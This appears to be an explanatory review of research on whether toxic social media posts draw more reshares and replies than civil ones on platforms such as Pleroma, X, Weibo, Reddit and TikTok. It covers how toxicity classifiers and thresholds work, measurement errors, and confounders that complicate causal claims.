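# Whether toxic posts get more reshares and replies than civil ones, and how this affects moderation

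## What counts as a toxic post and as engagement

Social media platforms count the likes, replies and reshares each post gets. Researchers have compared these counts for rude, insulting posts and for polite ones. Several found that toxic posts get more reshares or replies, while others found no difference or the reverse. This matters for moderation because a post that spreads quickly may reach most of its audience before a moderator sees it, and a platform that limits such posts may lose some activity. The answer also depends on measurement, since two researchers looking at the same posts can set different thresholds for "toxic" or count different reactions.

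### Defining and scoring toxicity

Much of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective, a free text-scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. Perspective gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It also scores insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity separately, but most researchers use only the toxicity score.

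Perspective is a classifier, software that learns to label new texts from examples people have labelled. According to a copy of Google's documentation posted online by ModsysML, a moderation software project, between three and ten paid raters judged each training comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats the documentation's example that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would find it toxic.

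That reading is only approximate. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. No real platform has that mix, so a score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any known share of readers. The review also found that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters could mark a comment toxic on either ground alone, so a rude joke that drives nobody away can count as toxic.

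To sort posts into two groups, a researcher picks a threshold score and calls every post above it toxic. Calling the rest "civil" means only that they scored below the threshold. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2022) used 0.5 for posts from 2017 to January 2021 on Pleroma, a network of independently run microblogging servers, and classified 12% of them as toxic. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) chose 0.531 after a check against human labels, and *The Constant in HATE* (2024) used 0.75 for Reddit. With a different classifier and a threshold of 0.82, *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) classified 0.8% of US legislators' tweets as uncivil.

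A low threshold counts mildly rude posts as toxic, along with some that aren't rude at all. A high threshold counts only the blatant cases and puts the mildly rude posts in the civil group. Either can make the difference between toxic and civil posts harder to see. Bin Zia and colleagues repeated their analysis at a threshold of 0.8 and got similar results, and any study of this kind ought to include such a check. No threshold will suit every reader, though. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) looked for the threshold that best matched each participant's own judgements, and for 21.6% of participants it was zero, which labels every comment toxic.

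Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to the notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page, and Jigsaw planned to stop taking new requests for access after February 2026. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun an old analysis that used Perspective. Old scores were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which researchers rescored a well-known set of texts with a later version and the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

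Researchers can use other tools instead of Perspective, such as Detoxify, a free downloadable classifier, or OpenAI's moderation service. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compared both with Perspective on tweets and found correlations of 0.85 for Detoxify and 0.72 for OpenAI's service, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hanley and Durumeric trained an open detector that beat Perspective on a standard test set. Other researchers give a general-purpose language model a definition of toxicity and ask it to label posts. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave eight such models Perspective's definition, with some rules for borderline cases, and compared their labels with human labels on 766 Reddit posts from between November 2022 and June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed most closely with the human labels. Of the posts it flagged, 73% were toxic by human judgement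 (its precision), and it caught 79% of all the toxic posts (its recall). GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic.

Language models can be much more accurate than Perspective where people write in slang. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied fans of romance games on Reddit and on Weibo, a Chinese platform, from January 2024 to May 2025. On Weibo, Perspective had a precision of 37% and a recall of 58%, even at its best threshold, 0.28. The language model DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 84% and a recall of 80%.

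### Neighbouring concepts and hard cases

Political scientists more often study incivility. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) define it as hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous political language and treat Perspective's toxicity as a broader, partly overlapping idea. Toxicity scores can also miss subtle incivility. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), people saw clear differences in civility between three American news programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell the programmes apart.

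Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, so "You are an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. Moral outrage is anger at conduct the writer thinks is wrong, and a post can express it without rude words, as in "The council knew the water was unsafe and told nobody." Hostility to an opposing group means an attack on the other side, such as supporters of a rival party, however the writer words it. Here, "hostile post" covers both toxic posts and attacks on an opposing group. A single post can fall into all of these categories.

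A definition of toxicity is easiest to test on posts whose wording doesn't match their intent. Friends who swear at each other for fun drive nobody away, so their posts should count as civil, but classifiers often label them toxic. According to Detoxify's documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, profanity scores as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". On Pleroma, Perspective flagged 46% of posts in a topic made up largely of swear words, compared with 12% of greetings and compliments. To prevent this mistake in their Weibo and Reddit labels, Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that a complaint about a game or its story was not toxic for swearing alone, but had to contain a direct insult, slur, threat or harassment.

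Adult content raises the same problem. Perspective flagged 80.7% of posts on one adult-themed Pleroma server as toxic, mainly because users discussed sex, which was presumably why they had joined.

Perspective can mis-score counter-speech, a reply that opposes abuse, for another reason. It scores each text alone, with no information about who is speaking to whom, so quoting an insult to condemn it raises the score. Even the name of a group can raise a score. In an example from Jigsaw, a naively trained model gave a harmless announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival a toxicity score of 0.82.

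A classifier that relies on surface wording will tend to make the reverse error and miss a polite call to exclude a group, such as "With respect, our town would be happier if families of that faith lived elsewhere." This post is arguably toxic by the definition, since it is disrespectful and could well make a member of that faith leave the discussion. *Beyond Hate* (2026) separated rude tone from intolerant content in a benchmark of hateful posts and found that the existing "hateful" labels matched intolerance in 89% of cases, but matched rudeness alone much less well. Political intolerance was an exception, because only 35% of the posts that delegitimised opposing political views or called for the elimination of political actors were labelled hateful. A hate-speech detector is therefore a poor measure of partisan hostility.

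### What classifier errors do to a comparison

Suppose that toxic posts really average T reshares and civil posts C. Let p be the share of flagged posts that are truly toxic, and m the share of unflagged posts that are toxic as well. If the misjudged posts get the same engagement as others of their true kind, the flagged group averages pT + (1 − p)C and the unflagged group mT + (1 − m)C. The measured gap is then

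(p − m)(T − C),

which is smaller than the true gap whenever the classifier makes mistakes. For GPT-5.4-mini on the 766 Reddit posts, p is 0.73 and m works out at about 0.04, so a study would recover some 69% of the true gap. With GPT-5-mini it would recover half. Törnberg and Chueri make the same argument about their own measure, for which the language model GPT-4.1 rated parliamentarians' tweets from 2017 to 2022 on a scale from 0 to 3. It caught 65% of the severely uncivil tweets, and 84% of its flags were right. They reason that such errors shrink the differences they report, provided the errors fall about evenly across parties, countries and years.

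Classification errors can exaggerate or hide the engagement gap between toxic and civil posts if they are more common among posts that spread widely or among posts that few people read. Friendly swearing that a classifier flags as toxic raises the toxic average and exaggerates the gap if it comes from widely shared jokes, but lowers that average if it comes from chatter with few readers. A popular rebuke that is counted as toxic because it quotes an insult also raises the toxic average. A polite but hostile post that spreads widely and is counted as civil raises the civil average, hiding a real difference.

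Among 24,311 toxic Weibo posts, those with slang or disguised spellings averaged 26.8 comments and 24.6 reshares, against 8.4 and 11.0 for the others. A classifier that doesn't recognize the slang would miss the toxic posts that get the most engagement on average, and so understate the engagement of toxic posts as a whole. On Pleroma, it is less clear whether adult content makes toxic posts look more or less engaging than civil ones. Posts in the "not safe for work" topic drew more reblogs than almost any other topic, but Perspective flagged only 3.3% of them, so they mostly raised the civil average. However, much of the talk on the adult server was counted as toxic.

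### Kinds of engagement

A reshare passes a post on to one's own followers. Twitter, now X, called this a retweet, Pleroma called it a reblog, and Mastodon, a similar network, calls it a boost (Bin Zia, He and colleagues, *Flocking to Mastodon*, 2023). A reply, or comment, is text that someone attaches to the post. A like is a one-click reaction that usually signals approval. A view records that the platform showed the post to somebody, and each platform has its own rule for when to count one.

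These reactions are poor substitutes for one another. A reshare brings a post new readers. A reply may be praise or a furious correction, so a post that everybody hates can collect many replies. Platforms also differ in what users can do, so a finding about retweets has no direct counterpart on TikTok or Reddit. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* that TikTok users engage by liking or commenting on videos and do not usually share them with their own followers, and that Reddit is built around communities and lacks the usual network of followers.

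A count is also different from an engagement rate, which divides the reactions by the number of times the platform showed the post. A post with 10 reshares from 1,000 views has a higher rate (1%) than one with 30 reshares from 10,000 views (0.3%), despite its lower count. On Pleroma, toxic posts got 140% more reblogs on average than civil ones, but accounts whose posts were toxic on average also had twice as many followers (142 against 70). We therefore can't tell from the counts alone whether a person who saw a toxic post was more likely to pass it on. Audience size is one of several confounders, which are factors that affect both a post's toxicity and its engagement.

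Averages can also mislead, because a few posts go viral and most get almost no engagement. If nine posts get 2 reshares each and a tenth gets 982, the mean is 100 but the median, the middle value, is 2. A higher mean for toxic posts may therefore reflect a few viral posts, while reporting only medians hides those posts entirely. On Pleroma, 60% of toxic posts got more than one reblog, compared with 16% of civil posts, so the difference was not confined to a few extreme cases.

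### Feeds and moderation actions

How often people see a post depends on the feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Pleroma worked this way during the study period and had no ranking algorithm. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how the platform predicts each viewer will react, using a formula that weighs likes, replies, reshares and other signals.

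Moderators can respond to a toxic post in several ways. They can remove it from the platform or demote it, which leaves it up but places it lower in the feed so that fewer people see it. They can also add a warning label, either as a notice on the post or as a screen in front of it, and let readers decide whether to continue. An account block or suspension stops the author from posting, or from reaching the people who set the block. On networks such as Pleroma and Mastodon, whose servers exchange posts, an administrator can also block an entire server, which shuts out everything its users write.

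Platforms sometimes combine these measures or apply them to whole communities. In 2018, Reddit banned forums that promoted eating disorders, and it "quarantines" others by putting a warning screen in front of them and removing them from public feeds.

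## Measured differences in reshares and replies

Researchers have compared the engagement of toxic and civil posts on platforms including Pleroma, X, Weibo, Reddit and TikTok. Toxic posts usually got more reshares, sometimes several times as many. The results for replies vary by platform. Hostile posts got more replies on Japanese-language X, and toxic posts got more on Reddit but fewer on Weibo. Most of the figures are not adjusted for differences in the posters' audiences or the posts' topics. The data run from 2017 to May 2025, and the platforms may rank posts differently now.

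### Reshares

Pleroma is a useful first case because it had no ranking algorithm that could have pushed toxic posts up the feed. Bin Zia and colleagues collected posts made between 1 January 2017 and 22 January 2021 from the 30 Pleroma servers with the most posts. They compared reblogs only for the 1,394,512 posts written by the servers' own 8,367 users, not for posts copied in from other servers. Perspective gave 17.6% of these posts a toxicity score above 0.5. Toxic posts averaged 2.4 times as many reblogs as civil ones (the 140% lead mentioned earlier), so they received about a third of all reblogs.

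Bin Zia and colleagues reported this comparison of reblog counts at only one toxicity threshold, so the gap could be larger or smaller for blatantly toxic posts alone. They also used a threshold of 0.8, but only to check the classifiers they trained to help server administrators. They gave no figures for replies. Differences in follower counts and topics could explain part of the gap in reblogs.

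The same study measured how far posts spread between servers. A Pleroma server receives a copy of an outside post when one of its users follows the author. Toxic posts reached three servers on average, compared with two for civil posts. Bin Zia and colleagues used the number of registered users on each server to estimate how many people each post reached. They estimated that toxic posts appeared on the timelines of 1.4 times as many people as civil posts, and that 92.3% of toxic posts reached more than one user, compared with 87% of civil posts. These are potential audiences, since a registered user may never log in.

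The difference in reach is also much less certain than the one in reblogs. A test of whether toxic and civil posts differed gave p-values of 0.85 for servers and 0.24 for users. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Neither result is close to that threshold, although Bin Zia and colleagues take the second as confirmation that toxic posts reach larger audiences.

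The gap in reshares was larger among accounts that governments and other political actors ran covertly on Twitter. In *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, Shafin and Ahmed (2025) used Twitter's public archive of such campaigns from 2018 to 2021, which holds 56.4 million posts by 42,405 accounts. Twitter linked these accounts to 18 countries and regions. Toxic posts averaged 6.04 reposts, about 4.3 times the average of 1.42 for other posts. The gap in likes was even larger, at 14.30 against 1.86. Toxic posts received only about 6% of all reposts because they were rare in these campaigns.

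Shafin and Ahmed used a broader definition of toxicity than the Pleroma study. They counted a post as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5 on any of six measures: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat or identity attack. This gave them 859,285 toxic posts (1.53%), but only two-thirds of these scored above 0.5 for toxicity itself. Two human raters each agreed with about 90% of the labels in a sample of 500 posts. The sample was entirely in English, although many of the campaigns used other languages.

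Much of the gap also comes from Russian accounts, which averaged 86.08 reactions (likes, reposts and replies together) per toxic post and 27.88 per civil post, compared with 20.63 and 3.46 across the whole archive. They wrote 21% of the toxic posts but only 6% of the civil ones, so they raised the toxic average much more than the civil one. Without them, the averages work out at about 3.7 and 2.0, and the gap shrinks from sixfold to less than twofold. In the campaigns from Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Catalonia, civil posts got more engagement than toxic ones.

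These numbers may be a poor measure of how ordinary readers respond. Accounts in a covert campaign often repost one another to make a message look popular, and the averages include those reposts. If the operators boosted their toxic posts more than their other posts, the gap would overstate the public's interest in toxic posts. The archive also mixes original posts with retweets. Reactions to a retweet are normally counted on the original post, so the civil average would be too low if the accounts mostly retweeted civil material.

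*The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media* (2022) reported a wider gap on Twitter for hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. Hateful posts were retweeted 22.10 times on average and normal posts 2.73 times, about an eightfold difference. Retweeting also lasted longer, averaging 310 hours for hateful posts and 48 hours for normal ones. However, the paper gives an average of 2.51 retweets for all posts together, which is lower than either group's average. That is impossible if all three figures describe the same posts with the same weights, so the exact ratio is doubtful.

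On Japanese-language X, the median "ragebait" post gained reposts only slightly faster than the median of other posts, and likes at about the same speed. Ragebait is written to provoke anger and is hostile, but it need not contain rude words. One example remarks that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing. *From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studied a 1% sample from October 2022 to June 2023, in which a classifier labelled 1.12 million posts as ragebait and 16.3 million as other posts. It measured how quickly posts gained engagement per 10,000 followers of the author.

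Two features of the method may have made this difference look smaller than it was. To track a post over time, Qi and colleagues needed to see it at least five times among the repost records. In a 1% sample, this would typically take several hundred reposts, so they were comparing posts that had already spread widely. Ragebait could still be more likely to get that far. The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test set that was half ragebait, 83% of the posts it flagged were labeled ragebait by the language model that had produced its training data. Ragebait is much rarer in ordinary posts, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the flagged posts there.

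*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023) reached a different result by looking at the author and the post separately. On three networks, including Reddit, highly hateful users started larger cascades (chains of reactions to one post), but the largest cascades tended to come from these users' less hateful posts. Cascades on Reddit consist of comments, so the finding covers replies as well as reshares.

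A similar split appeared on Chirper, a social network whose users are all AI agents. According to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), agents that posted toxic content got more engagement overall than other agents, but 80% of them got slightly more on their civil posts than on their toxic ones. The other 20% got far more on their toxic posts. AI agents' behaviour is weak evidence about human readers, but the example shows that an account that posts toxic content can be popular even when its civil posts get more engagement.

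### Replies and comments

Among the state-run accounts, toxic and civil posts differed much less in replies than in reposts. Toxic posts averaged 0.29 replies and civil posts 0.19, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 4.3 for reposts. Shafin and Ahmed found a similar contrast when they compared accounts instead of posts. Accounts with at least one toxic post got more reposts per post than the others (0.81 against 0.47), but slightly fewer replies (0.22 against 0.25). Accounts boosting each other's posts could produce this pattern, because reposting takes a single click and a convincing reply takes more effort.

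Japanese X showed the opposite pattern. Ragebait gained replies clearly faster than other posts from the first few hours until several days later, but its lead in reposts was slight. The same was true of quotes, which are reposts with a comment added. In a related set of posts, Qi and colleagues classified 52% of replies to ragebait as negative, compared with 21% of replies to other posts. For quotes, the figures were 63% and 23%. A quote that attacks a post still shows it to the quoter's followers, so critics can spread ragebait too.

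Zhang and colleagues' study of game fans on Weibo and Reddit provides the clearest evidence that whether toxic posts get more replies depends on the platform. They collected 239,880 Weibo posts and 380,165 Reddit posts from January 2024 to May 2025. The posts came from six communities on each platform, four for romance games and two for games in general. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the Weibo posts as toxic or civil, and GPT-4o mini labelled the Reddit posts. Toxic posts tended to have fewer comments than civil ones in all six Weibo communities, and more in all six Reddit communities.

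Zhang and colleagues did not publish average comment counts for toxic and civil posts. Instead, they used logistic regression to estimate how the odds that a post was toxic changed with its likes and comments. The odds are the probability that a post is toxic divided by the probability that it is not. If the coefficient for comments is β, then an increase of one standard deviation in comments (a measure of how much the counts vary) multiplies the odds by

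e^β.

The odds fell by 87% (β = −2.01) for fans of the romance game *Love and Deepspace* on Weibo, but by only 4% for *Genshin Impact*, a general adventure game.

The effects on Reddit were mostly small. In five of the six communities, the same increase in comments raised the odds by between 1% and 20%. In the sixth, the forum for *Mr. Love*, another romance game, the odds more than doubled, but the sample included only 419 posts from that forum, and probably fewer than 20 of them were toxic.

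Likes followed no consistent pattern on either platform. In Zhang and colleagues' regression table, toxic Weibo posts had fewer likes than civil ones in four of the six communities and slightly more in the other two, which were broad keyword searches. The researchers nonetheless summarise the Weibo result as fewer likes and comments for toxic posts. On Reddit, toxic posts had more likes in half of the communities and fewer in the other half. The study did not compare reposts of toxic and civil posts, since its repost figures cover only different kinds of toxic post on Weibo.

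Zhang and colleagues suggest that Weibo may make toxic posts less visible, while Reddit's design may reward argument, but they had no view counts to test this. They also left out posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed. If Weibo had removed the most provocative toxic posts, the rest could have unusually few reshares and replies even if Weibo had not made them less visible.

Engagement may not rise steadily with toxicity. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) examined about 1.1 million Reddit comments that could receive replies. People replied more to comments with ordinary toxicity scores and to those with scores above 0.8 than to those in between. A threshold of 0.5 would group the middle comments with the very toxic ones, which could hide a real difference for the worst comments. The study still concluded that people generally prefer to keep replying to civil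 comments.

In *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2022) found that Twitter conversations from April 2020 with at least one toxic tweet were longer but involved fewer people than those without one. This doesn't show that toxic tweets get more replies, since the toxic tweet may come late in the conversation.

### Combined counts and missing platforms

Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, collected 51,680 American political videos from 1 January to 7 November 2024. They used Perspective to score transcripts of speech in the videos for toxicity. They
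 combined likes, comments and shares into a single count, so their result does not separate reshares from replies. Toxic videos had 2.3% more of these interactions than similar civil videos with the same number of views. This is closer to a difference in engagement rate than in raw counts, because it leaves out any extra interactions toxic videos would get if TikTok's feed showed them to more people.

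The details make the result look even smaller. The regression table in the *Regression model selection, specification, and full results appendix* (2025) covers 37,929 videos and uses a continuous toxicity score. The model adjusts the estimate for political leaning, so the main estimate of 0.023 applies only to Democratic-leaning videos. The estimate is 0.017 for Republican-leaning videos and 0.009 for non-partisan ones. The intercept is zero, which suggests that Biswas and colleagues standardised the variables. If so, 0.023 is a fraction of a standard deviation, not a percentage. The sample also favours successful authors, because the researchers found new accounts through videos that other users had liked.

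Researchers have measured how common toxic posts are on Mastodon and Bluesky, but not how much engagement they get. In *Analyzing Toxic Behavior and Its Impact on the Mastodon Community*, Kamburugamuwa and Scrivner (2026) scored about a million posts from 1 to 3 May 2025 and found low average toxicity on nearly every server. They did not compare boosts or replies between toxic and civil posts. They also give the average score of the most toxic server as 0.214 in one place and 0.175 in another, so their prevalence figures need some caution.

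*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) covers posts, reposts and replies from 9 January to 4 March 2024, around the time the network opened to the public. Toxicity was also low on Bluesky. Two of the five largest communities were political, and in the more toxic of these, only 3.7% of the median user's posts were toxic. Nogara and colleagues did not compare how many reposts or replies toxic and civil posts received, although Bluesky's public data would allow it. None of these studies covers Threads or YouTube.

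### Where the figures agree and differ

The table gives the figure for toxic, hateful or ragebait posts first and the figure for other posts second. A dash means the study did not make the comparison.

| Study | Platform and date of data | Sample | How posts were classified | Reshares | Replies or comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Zia and colleagues | Pleroma, January 2017 to January 2021 | 1,394,512 posts | Perspective toxicity above 0.5 | 140% more on average; 60% v 16% got more than one | – |
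| Shafin and Ahmed | Twitter, state-run campaigns, 2018 to 2021 | 56.4 million posts | Any of six Perspective scores above 0.5 | 6.04 v 1.42 | 0.29 v 0.19 |
| *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media* | Twitter, published 2022 | Retweet cascades | Hateful or normal | 22.10 v 2.73 | – |
| Qi and colleagues | Japanese-language X, October 2022 to June 2023 | 17.4 million posts; speed measured only for widely reposted ones | Ragebait classifier | Slightly faster growth per follower | Clearly faster growth per follower |
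| Zhang and colleagues | Weibo game communities, January 2024 to May 2025 | 239,880 posts | Labels from DeepSeek-V3 | – | Fewer in all six communities |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reddit game communities, January 2024 to May 2025 | 380,165 posts | Labels from GPT-4o mini | – | More in all six communities |
| *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* | Reddit, published 2024 | About 1.1 million comments | Toxicity score | – | More for ordinary and very toxic comments than for those in between |
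| Biswas and colleagues | TikTok, January to November 2024 | 37,929 political videos in the regression | Perspective score, no threshold | 2.3% more likes, comments and shares combined, at equal views | Included in the combined count |

In every comparison in the table that counts reshares separately, toxic or hostile posts get more of them, both on Twitter and on a network with a chronological feed. Their lead ranges from slight to about eightfold. The two largest ratios come from unusual samples (hateful posts and covert state campaigns), and problems with each make its exact size doubtful. None of these comparisons covers posts made after June 2023.

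The studies disagree about replies, and about whether the gap between toxic and civil posts is larger in replies or reposts. For the state-run accounts, it was much larger in reposts, while for ragebait on Japanese X, it was larger in replies. Both results could be true of the posts studied, because coordinated reposting would widen the repost gap in the first study, and selecting posts that had already spread would narrow it in the second.

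The disagreement between Weibo and Reddit is harder to explain by differences in method. The same researchers studied similar communities on both platforms over the same months, using the same definition of toxicity. They used a different language model for each platform, but both models labelled posts fairly accurately. Something about the platforms or their users probably made toxic posts attract more comments on one platform and fewer on the other.

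## Why a higher count does not show that toxicity caused it

Toxic posts can collect more reshares than civil ones even if readers don't care about tone. This happens, for example, if the accounts that write most of the toxic posts also have the largest audiences. Toxicity itself attracts the extra reshares only if the same accounts would get fewer reshares for polite versions of the same posts, and we can't determine that by comparing the averages for toxic and civil posts.

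Suppose author A gets 40 reshares on every post, toxic or civil, and half of A's 100 posts are toxic. Author B gets 2 reshares on every post, and 5 of B's 100 posts are toxic. The averages are then

toxic: (50 × 40 + 5 × 2) / 55 = 36.5
civil: (50 × 40 + 95 × 2) / 145 = 15.1.

Toxic posts appear to get about 140% more reshares, although toxicity makes no difference to how often either author is reshared. The gap arises because A, who gets more reshares than B, wrote 50 of the 55 toxic posts but only 50 of the 145 civil ones. If B had written 50 toxic posts and A only 5, toxic posts would average 5.5 reshares and civil ones 26.9, and toxicity would seem to reduce resharing.

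The gap in reblogs on Pleroma was also 140%. The example shows that a gap of that size can arise even if toxicity has no effect on reblogs, but it doesn't prove that Pleroma's gap arose this way.

### What else differs between toxic and civil posts

An account with more followers tends to get more reshares for the same post, so audience size raises the toxic average if toxic posts come from larger accounts. On Pleroma, accounts that were toxic on average had twice as many followers as the others, but this explains less of the reblog gap than it might seem to, because most toxic posts must have come from the other accounts. The toxic accounts made up 12.7% of users and wrote only 28 posts each, compared with 188 for the others. In total, the toxic accounts wrote about 30,000 posts, while Perspective flagged about 245,000 posts as toxic. The two follower averages therefore don't show how large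 the audiences for most toxic posts were.

The follower difference is also statistically weak (p = 0.96), and larger followings may be a result of reblogs rather than a cause. Bin Zia and colleagues suggest that toxic posts attract reblogs, which then bring the posters more followers. If so, comparing accounts with equal followings would remove part of toxicity's real effect along with the confounding. Salehabadi and colleagues found that on Twitter in April 2020, accounts in conversations with a toxic tweet had a higher mean follower count than accounts in other conversations (7,459 against 5,841) but a lower median (292 against 503).

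Apart from audience size, authors also differ in how famous they are and in whether their followers reshare almost everything. Sprejer, Margetts and colleagues (2021), in *An influencer-based approach to understanding radical right viral tweets*, studied 35 accounts with influence in the UK from 8 July 2020 to 9 January 2021. The accounts' average engagement ranged from 4 to 12,385 retweets, quotes and replies per post. In their statistical model, differences between accounts accounted for 74% of the variation in engagement. The more toxic accounts also tended to get more engagement, which widens the gap between toxic and civil posts. Differences between authors would narrow that gap on a platform where the most popular accounts are polite.

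A post's topic can raise or lower the average number of reshares for toxic posts. On Pleroma, 31% of posts about politics and 46% of posts about human rights (mainly gender issues) were toxic, compared with 6% of posts about COVID-19 and the economy. If people reshare political posts more than other posts regardless of tone, the average for toxic posts will rise. The sexual topics that drew the most reblogs have the opposite effect, because few of their posts counted as toxic. News events can also affect the average. During a televised election debate, people may write angrier posts while more people than usual are online to reshare them.

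The community in which a post appears also affects how much engagement it gets. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) reports that toxic comments got slightly higher scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in 15 forums that Reddit later banned than elsewhere on the site. If toxic posts cluster in communities that reward them, their average will be higher than the same posts would get from a general audience. If those communities have few readers, the average will be biased downward instead.

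Among the radical-right influencers, a post one standard deviation longer than the author's average got 21% more engagement. Length therefore raises the average engagement of toxic posts if they are longer than civil ones, and lowers it if they are mostly short insults. The type of post mattered far more. A reply got only 5% of the engagement of a similar original tweet, while adding a video more than tripled engagement. If many toxic posts are replies, a study that mixes replies with original posts will make toxicity look much less popular than it is.

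Coordinated accounts can raise the average number of reshares and replies that toxic posts get, as they may have done in the state-run campaigns on Twitter. In his work on deleted political tweets, Bastos describes large networks of automated accounts that amplify hyperpartisan posts and disappear after the campaign. Adjusting for follower counts won't reliably correct for this, because influencers may use bots to inflate their engagement, their following or both, as Sprejer and colleagues point out.

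A feed can raise toxic posts' reshare and reply counts by showing them to more people, or lower the counts by demoting them. Pleroma had no ranking algorithm, so ranking can't explain the gap there. Elsewhere, ranking is harder to account for because toxicity may be one reason for the extra exposure. If readers respond to insults and the feed then shows those posts to more people, the additional views are part of toxicity's effect. Raw counts include responses from these views, which the TikTok comparison at equal views leaves out, but they also include responses from any exposure that toxic posts got for unrelated reasons.

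Finally, some posts disappear before researchers collect them. In *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, Küpfer (2024) tried to re-download the tweets in 16 published political science datasets on 17 May 2023. On average, 78% of tweets were still available in the ten ordinary datasets, but only 36% in the six on sensitive subjects such as hate speech, terrorism and disinformation. Fewer than 20% remained in a dataset of violent tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. Twitter was responsible for over half of these removals. In the other cases, users had deleted the tweet, made their account private or closed it.

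Removals by a platform probably make the average for toxic posts too low, because widely seen posts are more likely to attract complaints. Removals by users would make it too high if people mostly delete toxic posts that got little response. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) recommends collecting posts in real time to avoid such losses. Sprejer and colleagues did this. By the end of their six months of collecting, 17,697 of the influencers' posts, about a third, were already unavailable because Twitter had suspended accounts.

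### The problem with whole conversations

Some researchers compare conversations instead of single posts, which creates a further problem. Salehabadi and colleagues examined 85,389 Twitter conversations that began with an English-language tweet between 24 and 26 April 2020. Each consisted of a main tweet and its direct replies from the next 48 hours. Conversations with at least one toxic tweet averaged 5.19 tweets, while the others averaged 2.37.

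A long conversation has more chances to include a toxic message. Suppose each message has a 5% chance of being toxic, whatever came before it. The probability that a thread of n messages contains at least one toxic message is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 9.75% for a thread of 2 messages and 64% for a thread of 20. Long threads will therefore look toxic even if toxicity has no effect on anyone's decision to reply.

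About 11% of the tweets in the Twitter data were toxic. At that rate, a 100-tweet conversation would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing no toxic tweet. The longest civil conversation had 96 tweets, and the longest toxic one had 6,101. Salehabadi and colleagues acknowledge that longer conversations may simply have more room for toxic tweets. Toxic conversations were still about 2.7 tweets longer after they adjusted for follower counts and other account features, but that adjustment does not remove the effect of length on the chance of including a toxic tweet.

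Similar arithmetic affects their other results. Among toxic conversations, those with a larger share of toxic tweets were shorter, which the researchers take as a sign that heavy toxicity discourages replies. But a single toxic tweet makes up 50% of a 2-tweet conversation and only 5% of a 20-tweet one. They also found that toxic conversations involve fewer people per tweet. Toxic conversations had more participants in total (5.02 against 2.31 on average), but a long exchange gives each person more chances to write again, which can lower the number of people per tweet.

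They also report that 34% of toxic conversations ended without a reply to the first toxic tweet, and suggest that toxicity may discourage people from replying. However, about 81% of all conversations consisted of one tweet and one reply, so most ended early anyway. Sorting conversations by the toxicity of the main tweet alone would be better, since its author writes it before anybody has replied.

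In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (2024), Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues use a measure that largely avoids this problem. They analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms, including Facebook, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The oldest were posted in 1989 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and the newest in January 2023 on Twitter. For each conversation, they calculated the fraction of comments that were toxic. If every comment had the same chance of being toxic, this fraction would not rise with the length of the conversation.

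The fraction of toxic comments rose with conversation length in almost all of the 25 datasets. When Avalle and colleagues shuffled the toxicity labels at random among the comments, the rise almost always disappeared. So long conversations do tend to be more toxic, but this doesn't show that toxicity makes them long.

Controversy could increase both toxicity and the number of replies. In four datasets from Facebook, Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, Avalle and colleagues inferred users' political leanings from the news outlets they had endorsed. Longer conversations were more toxic and included users with a wider range of political leanings. In all but one dataset, toxicity was also higher during the busiest burst of comments than just before it. Readers may have been reacting to insults, or a heated disagreement may have produced both the insults and the burst.

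Other results in the same study suggest toxicity has little influence on who takes part. As conversations went on, the number of different people per comment usually fell, while the share of toxic comments stayed roughly level. Participation followed nearly the same pattern in toxic conversations as in civil ones. Avalle and colleagues conclude that toxicity is "neither a deterrent to user involvement nor an engagement amplifier".

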